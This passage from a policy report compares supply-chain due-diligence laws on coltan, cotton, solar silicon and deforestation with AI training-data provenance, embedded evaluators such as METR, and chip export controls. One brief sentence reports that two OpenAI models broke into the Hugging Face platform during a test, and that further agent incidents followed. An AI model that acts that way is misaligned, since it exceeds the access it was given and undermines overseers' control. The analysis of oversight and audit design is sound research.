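Most of the failures in these supply chains came to light through people who had no right to inspect the company involved.

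| What audits or papers missed | Who exposed it | What they could examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubaya coltan in Rwanda's exports | UN experts | Witnesses and satellite images |
| Rubaya coltan at audited smelters | Global Witness | Traders who sold it, and customs data |
| Cattle from Apyterewa | EIA | Government transit permits |
| Xinjiang cotton in Shein's clothes | Bloomberg | Garments it bought |
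| Sanctioned birch plywood in the EU | Earthsight | Traders, through undercover work |
| Coached workers at Ali Enterprises | Survivors and reporters | The workers' own experience |

Unlike a smelter's auditor, the investigators from Global Witness could not enter the plant or read its purchase records. But the auditor relied mainly on evidence from the smelter and its suppliers, while the investigators could check the official account against evidence from smugglers and customs databases, which the smelter did not control.

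These cases don't show how often audits fail, because an audit that leads a manager to unlock the fire exits rarely makes the news. Outside investigations are also slow and selective. The one into Rwanda's coltan took a year, and the investigators could not force anyone to answer. Five of the smelters' other suppliers might have been just as bad, but in a country that no campaign group was watching.

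### What lawsuits and leaks revealed about training data

Outsiders have also produced much of the hard evidence about AI training data, often using a legal power that the coltan investigators lacked. This power, called discovery, lets each side in an American lawsuit demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which ended in a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The judge's June 2025 ruling described where the books had come from. One of the company's founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis later that year. In 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate collection. Anthropic kept these files in a central library with books it had bought and scanned, and chose sets of books from that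 library for training.

No test of the finished model could have shown who downloaded the books or from where, but the company's internal records did.

In a similar case against Meta, documents that became public in early 2025 included employees' messages about downloading pirated books. The plaintiffs said Meta had taken more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries. In 2024 the news site 404 Media published a spreadsheet leaked from Runway, a company that makes video generators. It listed YouTube channels and pirated films that Runway had apparently collected for training.

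Discovery requires a lawsuit, and the plaintiff needs some reason to think that the developer used her work. Courts keep many documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes more of them public. Discovery also comes late. The ruling against Anthropic came four years after the first downloads, when the company had already trained and sold several generations of models.

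### Assessors inside AI companies

An auditor working inside the company could in principle see the same records much sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise, which included help in assessing the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Alignment here means whether a model reliably does what its developers intend.

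Access to Anthropic's internal AI tools began in October with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

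This is a real change from the earlier terms. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 risk report using written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that Anthropic chose to share. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

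The first results of the closer access came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

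METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. This suggests that METR was not limited to publishing what its client liked. Readers still cannot check the disagreement, because they cannot see most of the evidence behind it.

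OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if customers are already using the model.

### The Gujarat rules applied to AI

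The METR arrangement has some of the features that worked in Gujarat and lacks others.

| Question | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, by lottery | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | METR raises its own money |
| Who repeats the work? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody with the same access |
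| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, from the second year | No |
| Who sees the full findings? | The regulator | Anthropic; the public sees a redacted version |

METR's funding puts it in a better position than most commodity auditors. It has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, so evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

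Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is much closer to the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It says the money should come from a shared or government fund, but none exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has other business with the company it evaluates.

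Social ties may also make auditors lenient. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because its staff is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, which gives some reason to take the concern about social closeness seriously. Embedded evaluators spend months with the same colleagues, but they also learn where to look, and a company cannot temporarily clean up for inspectors who are there every day. Replacing some of the six each year would keep part of that knowledge while limiting familiarity.

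Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. An engineering college in Gujarat could sample the same outlet as the auditor and measure the same pollutant. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't yet make standard claims about safety that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two honest teams could look at the same evidence and disagree, so paying auditors for accuracy makes little sense until there is a way to establish the correct answer.

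Provenance is more like pollution in this respect, because whether a dataset contains a certain novel has a right answer, and a second expert can search the same copy. But none of the published assessments addresses this question. METR's list of publications up to November 2026 covers dangerous abilities, misbehaving agents, monitoring systems and the speed of AI research, but includes no title on where training data came from. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

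A provenance audit would still be possible despite that secrecy, because the auditor wouldn't need to publish the recipe. A regulator could choose the auditor at random, pay her from a levy on all developers, and give her a list of 10,000 books to look for. She would report only how many she found and whether the developer had a licence for each. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the searches. The developer would give up far less secrecy than METR's work requires, since a count of unlicensed books does not help a competitor train a better model.

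Both teams would still be searching the copy the developer gave them. In *Bartz*, the evidence of piracy came from the company's own records of what it had downloaded, so an auditor would need records like these and the right to question the people who collected the data. METR's six evaluators may already be able to open some of these records. Their agreement would have to cover provenance and specify what happens if Anthropic ends their access halfway through.

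## What the laws changed and what they displaced

A due-diligence law can improve companies' paperwork, make supply to the regulated market cleaner, or reduce harm in the world, and it can achieve one of these without the others. A phone maker can file a more accurate conflict-minerals report without changing what it buys. It can also stop buying Congolese tantalum without making anyone in the DRC safer, if another buyer takes the mine's output or the armed group starts robbing villages instead. Economists have measured all three outcomes for section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act.

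### Fuller reports and fewer Congolese minerals

Companies' disclosures improved. In the first years of reporting, they named 1,041 smelters and refiners, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*. Before the law, the OECD and US authorities had publicly identified only about 180. But most companies that investigated further in 2023 still could not determine where their minerals came from, so they had learned much more about their smelters than about the mines.

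More companies also bought from a smelter, directly or indirectly, once it was certified, according to *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The shift towards certified smelters was larger among companies whose filings many people had downloaded, which suggests that they were protecting their reputations. But certification is an imperfect measure of clean supply, since smelters that probably processed Rubaya's coltan passed their audits.

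The law required only a report, but many buyers avoided the region because leaving was easier than investigating every mine. In 2011 a coalition of electronics companies that included Apple and HP stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their ore was conflict-free. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of the eastern DRC's tin, then stopped buying there, according to *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018).

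*No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) uses data on trade between countries to measure the law's effect. It compares how exports of the "3T" minerals (tin, tantalum and tungsten) changed after the law in the DRC and its neighbours with how they changed in other producing countries. It also compares 3T exports with exports of other minerals, because a war or a blocked road would probably have reduced the region's exports of those too. The paper estimates that the region's 3T exports fell by 76.5%, as much as they would have under an extra 25% import tariff. Other countries' exports of the same minerals rose by 22%.

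The cost to the regulated companies was small by comparison. Their administrative costs rose by 4.2% relative to sales, or about $30,000 a year for an average company.

### Ore that went through legal havens

Some of the ore took a less direct route. Moreau-Kastler uses the term "legal havens" for places whose laws make it hard for outsiders to learn who is trading what. To identify them, she scored 191 territories on financial secrecy, anonymous companies, rules that make detection less likely, and lack of cooperation with foreign authorities. The scoring accounts for administrative capacity, so a poor country doesn't count as a haven merely because its records are bad.

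After the law passed, the share of the region's 3T exports that went to havens rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Moreau-Kastler attributes 18% of the fall in exports to avoidance through havens, down from 24% in the 2025 summary. The havens then exported more of these minerals to countries with smelters that supplied the regulated US companies. The diversion was strongest for exporters near the Kivu provinces, the most violent area.

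Traders had a good reason to do this because the price of 3T minerals in the region fell by about 16%, while buyers elsewhere still paid the world price. Havens bought the ore cheaply and avoided the cost of due diligence.

Trade statistics can't identify a particular bag of conflict ore, and some of the diverted ore may have come from peaceful mines that couldn't afford the new paperwork. Moreau-Kastler found that the havens' role as tax havens did not explain the pattern. Her estimate also misses a large part of the problem, because ore smuggled from the DRC into Rwanda stays within the group of countries the law covers.

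### Violence around the mines

Congress wanted to reduce violence by cutting off armed groups' income. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) compared territories of the eastern DRC that the law targeted with territories it did not, before and after July 2010. It found that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted battles towards gold-mining areas.

They explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to tax a tin mine for years has a reason to let the miners work in peace. If the tin buyers leave, the group may rob nearby villages instead, or fight another group for a gold mine. Section 1502 covers gold too, but gold is much easier to smuggle than bulky tin ore.

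Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and three more years of data. In simplified form, their model is

*P*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + β₁*D*ᵢₜ + β₂(*D*ᵢₜ × *T*ᵢ) + β₃(*D*ᵢₜ × *G*ᵢ) + controls,

where *P*ᵢₜ is the chance of a battle in territory *i* in month *t*. *D*ᵢₜ is 1 in targeted territories from July 2010 and 0 otherwise, and *T*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the numbers of 3T and gold mines. The terms *a*ᵢ and *b*ₜ account for lasting differences between territories and for events, such as elections, that affect the whole region in a given month. The controls include mineral prices, rainfall and recent fighting.

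After the law passed, every ten gold mines in a targeted territory added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a battle. The average targeted territory had 46.8 gold mines, which added 5.6 points to the pre-law chance of 12.7%, an increase of 44%.

If fighters moved from targeted territories into the comparison territories, this method would underestimate the effect. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, therefore compared the DRC with African countries outside the law and found a larger increase than the earlier studies had, but he found no effect when he pooled all the countries the law covers. When whole countries are compared, other events in the DRC after 2010, such as the M23 rebellion of 2012, can look like effects of the law.

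The newest study, *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), goes up to 2022. GAO's 2024 report appears to contain the same analysis, so the two should count as one result. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the result.

| Study | What it compared | Years | Estimated effect on violence |
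| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parker and Vadheim | Targeted and other territories in the eastern DRC | 2004–2012 | Looting up by at least 143% |
| Stoop and colleagues | The same, with more mines | 2004–2015 | With average gold mining: battles up 44%, looting 51%, violence against civilians 28% |
| Bloem, early version | The DRC and African countries outside the law | 2004–2016 | Conflict about twice as frequent |
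| Baik and colleagues | Mining and other areas, in countries inside and outside the law | 2010–2019 | Conflicts in covered mining areas down about 35% after 2014 |
| Rockmore and colleagues | Targeted and other territories in the eastern DRC | 2004–2022 | With average gold mining: violent events 69% more likely |

Baik and colleagues are the exception partly because they count the law's effects from a later date. They compare the years from 2015, after companies had filed their first reports, with 2010 to 2014, while the other studies count effects from the law's passage in July 2010. Suppose an area had 10 battles a year before the law, 20 a year from 2010 to 2014, and 13 a year after that. The final figure is 35% lower than in the middle period but 30% higher than before the law.

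This objection from Rockmore and colleagues is strong because buyers left well before the first reports were due. Baik and colleagues can reply that they wanted to measure what the reports added, and that companies needed time to trace their suppliers. Rockmore and colleagues also point out that a local monitoring project that began in 2017 probably increased the number of recorded incidents. That should have made a decline harder to find, so it doesn't explain the decline that Baik and colleagues found.

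The studies disagree less about gold than about 3T minerals. Even Baik and colleagues, who found a clear decrease in conflict in the DRC's 3T territories, found weak evidence of an increase in its gold territories. Rockmore and colleagues found no consistent effect in 3T territories. One of their checks is hard to interpret because they describe more violence in the territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, but the coefficients in their table are negative, which would mean less violence.

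Supporters of the law could point to changes at the mines. Advocacy groups said that armed groups' profits from 3T minerals had fallen by 65% within two years, and later that fighters and soldiers had left two-thirds of the 3T mines surveyed. Bloem, in *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating ‘Conflict Minerals’ in Africa’s Great Lakes Region*, also found signs that armed groups were slightly less likely to be present at targeted mines. But the number of workers there fell by about half. The UN reported that some armed groups that left mines turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil for income.

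### Infant deaths near the mines

Miners' families lost income even where no armed group had controlled the mine. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied the effect on babies, using a 2013 survey that asked mothers when their children were born and whether any had died. They compared villages within 20 km of a 3T mine in the targeted zone with villages farther from such mines in the same zone, and with villages near 3T mines outside it.

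One study estimates that the law raised infant mortality from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births. Mothers near the targeted mines also used fewer health goods such as bed nets, which suggests poverty was part of the cause. The study found no such increase near gold mines, which had largely escaped the boycott.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Infant mortality fell near 3T mines outside the zone, and some of those mines may have gained customers because of the boycott. If so, part of the estimated gap comes from falling mortality outside the zone rather than rising mortality inside it.

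The DRC's government also banned artisanal mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Researchers usually treat the ban as a response to the American law, but a similar law elsewhere might not lead to a ban. A rule that gave buyers a reason to stay and inspect mines might have done less damage.

Parker and colleagues calculate that to offset the extra deaths, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent incidents near a baby's village in the first year of life. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample had enough violence nearby for that to be possible.

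### Clean goods for strict markets

A supplier can obey a strict country's law by changing which customers get which goods. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023), a study from Sheffield Hallam University, found that several of the largest solar manufacturers had set up separate supply lines for the United States that avoided silicon from Xinjiang. Their other products could still contain it.

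The arithmetic makes this easy. Let *c* be the share of world output that is clean and *r* the share that strict markets buy. As long as

*r* ≤ *c*,

suppliers can satisfy every strict buyer without changing anything at the source. If 35% of the world's solar silicon came from Xinjiang and strict markets bought 15%, the other 65% would cover their needs more than four times over. All the Xinjiang silicon could still go to everyone else.

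Crawford and Murphy put Xinjiang's share of solar-grade silicon at about 35%, down from 45%. That is encouraging, but Xinjiang's output could still have risen if factories elsewhere grew faster. If more markets adopted strict rules, *r* would rise. The EU's forced-labour ban, due to apply from December 2027, could therefore have a larger effect than the EU's own imports suggest, because it would leave fewer places to sell panels linked to forced labour.

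The evidence of separate cotton lines is weaker. Researchers have linked clothing sold in Europe to suppliers with ties to Xinjiang, but this doesn't show that the suppliers moved the clothing there because of the American law. *Laundering Cotton*, an earlier study from Sheffield Hallam, described Chinese yarn and fabric going to garment factories in countries such as Indonesia and Sri Lanka, and from there to Western brands. It came out in November 2021, before Congress passed the UFLPA, so the route existed before the law gave exporters a new reason to use it.

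Companies can also avoid the rules by selling products that aren't on the regulated list. The EUDR's original list included coffee beans, roasted or not, but left out instant coffee, which the Commission proposed adding in 2026. Under that original list, a factory outside the EU could turn beans from unmapped farms into instant coffee and sell it in Europe without providing the farms' coordinates. A factory inside the EU would need coordinates for the same beans, which gives companies a reason to move processing abroad. Nobody yet knows how much coffee would be sold this way.

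### Programmes that cover a whole country

A government can reduce this kind of sorting by applying the new standard to all its farmers. *How the EUDR Is Already Driving Forest Governance Reform* (Brack 2026), a report for Forest Trends, found over 60 government initiatives linked to the EUDR in at least 25 producer countries as of February 2026. Nineteen of the countries were working on traceability systems, 12 on registering farmers and seven on reviewing or reforming their laws.

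These efforts matter beyond exports to Europe. A company can map the farms that supply its own shipments, but it can't settle who owns the land or create a national register. Brack contrasts such registers with "compliance islands", where exporters bring only the part of the crop that goes to Europe into compliance. The efforts are strongest in cocoa and coffee countries, where Europe buys a large share of the crop. This is as one would expect, since the larger Europe's share, the harder it is to supply it from farms that already comply.

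Brack did not assess the quality of the programmes, and many are only announcements. They are evidence of better paperwork, or of plans for it, but not yet of less deforestation. Some programmes will also have to resolve legal conflicts. Ivory Coast's Forest Code, for example, counts clearing as deforestation only on state forest land, so a farmer can legally clear trees elsewhere and still break the European rule.

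The best evidence that restrictions on buyers can save forest comes from a voluntary agreement. In 2006 the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, both inside and outside the Amazon. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade.

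Some soy farming moved elsewhere. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used an economic model of the soy market and found that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 43% to 50% of the forest saved by such policies, while almost no clearing moved abroad. If the same proportion applied to the moratorium, its net saving would still be large, at about 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres.

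The moratorium worked better than Dodd-Frank for several likely reasons. The traders who joined bought most of the region's soy, which left few other buyers. Satellites could detect deforestation directly. Farmers could also keep selling soy from land they had already cleared, whereas Congolese miners lost customers even at peaceful mines.

The agreement has since weakened. The state of Mato Grosso passed a law removing tax benefits from companies that took part, and in January 2026 the trade association Abiove, whose members include Cargill and Bunge, began to withdraw from the agreement. The estimates from the first decade therefore don't measure how much forest the agreement protects now.

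### Training abroad, separate models and rented chips

For AI, better paperwork would mean more accurate accounts of training data. Cleaner supply would mean that models sold in a regulated market came from permitted data and compute. Less harm would mean different things depending on the rule's purpose, such as fewer developers using books without permission, or less access to advanced computing for a country under export controls. AI companies could avoid these rules by training abroad, selling different models in different markets, or renting chips they cannot buy.

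A developer that trains in another country can already escape some copyright claims. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a London case, Getty dropped its training claim in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Other countries have looser rules. Japan, for example, has broadly allowed copying for data analysis since 2019. But developers also choose data centres for their chips and electricity, so training abroad does not prove that a developer moved to escape copyright law, and the idea that any has done so remains conjecture.

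The EU has tried to close this route by tying its rule to the sale of the model. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright opt-outs wherever they trained the models. A preamble guides how courts read a law but does not create a duty on its own. Even if courts accept this reading, the rule would apply only to models sold in the EU.

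That could lead developers to make separate models. Companies have already withheld models from particular markets. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, did not let companies based in the EU use the model directly, although Europeans could use products that others had built with it. So a developer can divide its customers by region. The equivalent of the separate solar lines would be a clean model for Europe and another trained on pirated books for everyone else, but the idea that any developer has done this is also conjecture.

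A solar company that splits its supply this way needs clean silicon for every panel it sells to a strict market, but an AI developer needs to train a clean model only once and can then copy it for every customer there. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 4.375 million chip-hours to train. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a second version would cost $8.75 million, plus any licences. The largest models cost far more, and a model trained on less text may also be worse, so many developers would probably prefer to sell one model everywhere or leave the strict market.

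The two models might not stay separate either. A developer could use the pirated-book model to generate synthetic text and train the European model on it, without having to name the books in the European model's public summary. European customers would get a model with cleaner sourcing records, but the books' authors would be no better off.

However, developers have rented chips abroad to get around controls. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a local data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model to bring home. A location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where their owner said they were.

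The US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, makes licences depend on who will use the chips. By 5 December it had been in force for only 16 days, too short to tell whether Chinese developers had lost access or found another route.

A Chinese developer could also rent through a nominally Singaporean company, divide its work among several data centres so that no single amount looks significant, or rely more on smuggled chips. Investigators would learn little about the first two routes from the accounts that Chinese companies close, and would need to look at new customers with as little business history as Megaspeed had.

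## How the rules were weakened after adoption

Companies can try to get a due-diligence law changed instead of rerouting their trade to escape it. Legislators can weaken the law without repealing it by postponing it, applying it to fewer companies or accepting weaker evidence. The agency in charge can also stop enforcing it, and a court can strike down part of it.

| How the law lost force | Case | When | What remained |
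| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postponement | Legislators moved the start of the EUDR from 2024 to 2026 | December 2024 and December 2025 | The importer's duty to give coordinates |
| Narrower scope | The EU raised the size threshold in its general due diligence directive | February 2026 | Duties for the very largest companies |
| Lighter evidence | The EUDR stopped requiring large downstream buyers to check the importer's work | December 2025 | A reference number, if the importer passes one on |
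| Non-enforcement | SEC staff said they would not pursue missing conflict minerals reports | April 2017 | The yearly form and the inquiry into origin |
| Litigation | A US court struck down a compulsory statement about conflict minerals | April 2014, confirmed August 2015 | The rest of the rule |

### Two delays to the deforestation law

The EUDR's main duties were due to start on 30 December 2024. That month the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, postponed them by a year. In December 2025 they added another year.

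The second delay came with changes to the duties. Under the 2023 text, a large chocolate maker that bought cocoa from an importer had to make sure the importer had done its due diligence, and then file its own statement. Now only the importer files, and the chocolate maker keeps the reference number of the importer's statement. Under guidance described in the European Commission's May 2026 review, the chocolate maker doesn't have to ask for that number. If none arrives, it may presume in good faith that its supplier is not the importer, so a missing number no longer gives it a reason to investigate.

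Some small producers in low-risk countries may give a postal address instead of coordinates, provided it clearly identifies the plot. Under the guidance, they may also use a land-registry entry, and a larger company may use either if the part of its business that produces the commodity is small enough.

The Commission calls these changes simplification. A second statement from the chocolate maker would have repeated the importer's evidence without adding anything about the farm, and the expected traffic risked overloading the EU database. Christine Schneider, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, said in its press release on the deal, *Deforestation law*, that the heart of the regulation "remains intact". That is largely true for cocoa from Ghana, because the importer must still supply coordinates for every plot.

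Critics see the changes as a retreat. In a 2026 policy brief for the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, Metodi Sotirov argued that the law was already delivering results and that further weakening would put those results at risk. Nestlé and Ferrero, which had already prepared for the law, were among the food companies that opposed the second delay. The delays also hurt exporters such as Sunbeth, which had paid for mapping and had to wait longer for any premium. Chocolate makers, which often have more money and staff than importers, no longer have to check the importers' work.

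The delays probably did more damage than the lighter paperwork. A second statement about the same plot would have exposed few false coordinates, but exporters learned from each delay that the next deadline might move too. The 2025 amendment was published in the EU's official journal on 23 December, one week before the law would otherwise have begun to apply.

This year's deadline looks firmer. Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reported that a September workshop for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt about the start date. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the date as 30 December.

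### Where the 75% saving comes from

The Commission estimates that its changes cut the yearly cost of complying with the EUDR by about 75%, from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. It calculated these totals by multiplying the number of companies by an assumed cost for each. It assumed that compliance costs an importer €10,000 a year if it buys from standard- or high-risk countries and €5,000 if it buys from low-risk countries.

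| Assumption in the Commission's model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of importers that buy from low-risk countries | 20% | 51% |
| Number of importers covered | 352,000 | 275,000 |
| Yearly cost for a small producer in a low-risk country | €500 | About €25 |
| Cost for a downstream buyer, as a share of the original cost | 100% | 5% or less |

The first row alone lowers the average importer's cost by 17%, because

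0.80 × €10,000 + 0.20 × €5,000 = €9,000, but

0.49 × €10,000 + 0.51 × €5,000 = €7,450.

The number of importers covered by the law falls because the list of products is changing. Legislators removed printed products, and the Commission proposed removing leather and retreaded tyres while adding a few other products. A leather importer would save money under this proposal because the law would no longer apply to it, not because its forms would be simpler.

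The model also leaves out one-off costs, such as new software and staff training. Its starting figure includes costs to downstream buyers and small European producers, most of which the Commission had left out of its original assessment. Part of the saving is therefore on costs that the Commission had not counted when it proposed the law.

The Commission estimates the law's yearly benefit at about €7 billion, valuing 208,000 hectares of avoided deforestation at €10,000 per hectare and 49 million tonnes of avoided emissions at €100 per tonne. This assumes that the law stops all the deforestation behind the products it covers. If clearing elsewhere cancelled half the gain, roughly as economists found for Brazilian soy, the benefit would be about €3.5 billion. The estimate is too low in another respect, because it counts only one year of benefits from forest that might stand for decades.

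Even €3.5 billion is more than the new cost, though less than half the old one. This comparison is rough because the two cost figures cover different products, but it supports the case for simplification better than the 75% figure does.

### A forbidden label and a missing report

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act originally required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued the SEC, arguing that this requirement violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

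A federal appeals court in Washington agreed in April 2014 and again, by two votes to one, in August 2015. The majority said the law made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if the company had only failed to trace its metal. It also found too little evidence that the label would reduce the fighting. The dissenting judge considered the label a factual statement whose meaning the law defined. The court left the origin inquiry, the due diligence and the report in place.

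SEC staff responded to the court's ruling on one phrase by no longer enforcing duties that the same court had upheld. In April 2017 they said they would not recommend enforcement action against a company that filed only its origin inquiry, even if the rule required due diligence and a full report. The acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, had questioned whether the rule was worth its cost.

Many companies kept doing due diligence even after the rules were weakened. In 2023, GAO still found enough of them to estimate how often the due diligence failed, and their customers kept sending them the industry's standard questionnaire.

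### Fewer companies and later dates

The EU's general due diligence directive was weakened more than the EUDR. The 2024 text applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. An amendment in February 2026 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The companies still covered were originally due to comply first, in July 2027, and now have until July 2029.

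The amendment also removed an EU-wide rule on civil liability, so national law determines whether an injured worker can sue. The turnover threshold for foreign companies rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion in the EU. An AI developer that Johnston expected the directive to cover soon would now need more than three times as much EU turnover before it applied.

German authorities eased enforcement before parliament changed the law. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' yearly reports under the supply-chain act and limit fines to serious violations. The enforcement agency, BAFA, stopped checking the reports soon afterwards. The bill kept the 1,000-employee threshold and the duty to look for abuses. The act had never created civil liability of its own.

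### Why some duties lasted

The UFLPA is the most demanding of these laws, and Congress has not loosened it. Several features may explain this, although that is an inference from a handful of laws. The act names an agency, CBP, whose officers hold the goods, so an importer gains nothing by ignoring it. By contrast, SEC staff could relax their rule by taking no action when a company failed to file a report. American yarn and fabric makers also benefit when customs stops competing imports, and their trade association lobbies for tougher enforcement.

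The EUDR also has named authorities, confiscation and well-prepared companies that want their rivals to face the same rules, but legislators still delayed it twice. Timing may matter more. The UFLPA's presumption took effect six months after the president signed the act. The EUDR gave companies 18 months and the general directive gave the first companies it covered three years, so opponents had time to return to the legislature before anyone had a working system to defend.

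The power to seize goods doesn't guarantee steady enforcement either. The value of the goods that U.S. Customs and Border Protection stopped under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act fell sharply in 2025, although Congress had not amended the act.

### The AI Act's delays and first enforcement

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act in much the same way. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. The rules now start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, a problem similar to the one with the EUDR's database.

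This delay affects provenance because Article 10 of the act requires developers who train models for high-risk systems to track how they collected their data and where it came from. The timetable did not change for the requirement to publish a summary of the training data for general-purpose models, which the AI Office can still enforce from 2 August.

The Commission had already weakened the summary, without any amendment to the act, when it designed the form in 2025. The form let developers leave out details such as the names of their licensors. The act's preamble says the summary should take account of trade secrets, but legislators never voted on those omissions. The Commission could restore some of the detail by revising the form if it decided that rights holders needed the information more than developers needed secrecy.

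Enforcement has at least begun. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that builds on someone else's model can push for enforcement by complaining about the provider's poor documentation or copyright policy.

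However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They also have more urgent work than checking lists of websites. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models.

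In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described these incidents as the first test, which suggests the Commission had not yet punished anyone over a training-data summary. Ten weeks without a penalty is too short a period to count as non-enforcement, but an office busy with dangerous models could easily leave the summaries for later.

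### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on training-data disclosure, so the rules American developers face come mainly from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, signed in December 2025, in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

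*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department supported a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a Minnesota law on AI tools that create fake nude images. The law does not concern provenance, but the case shows that the federal government will side with a developer against a state.

### xAI's case against California

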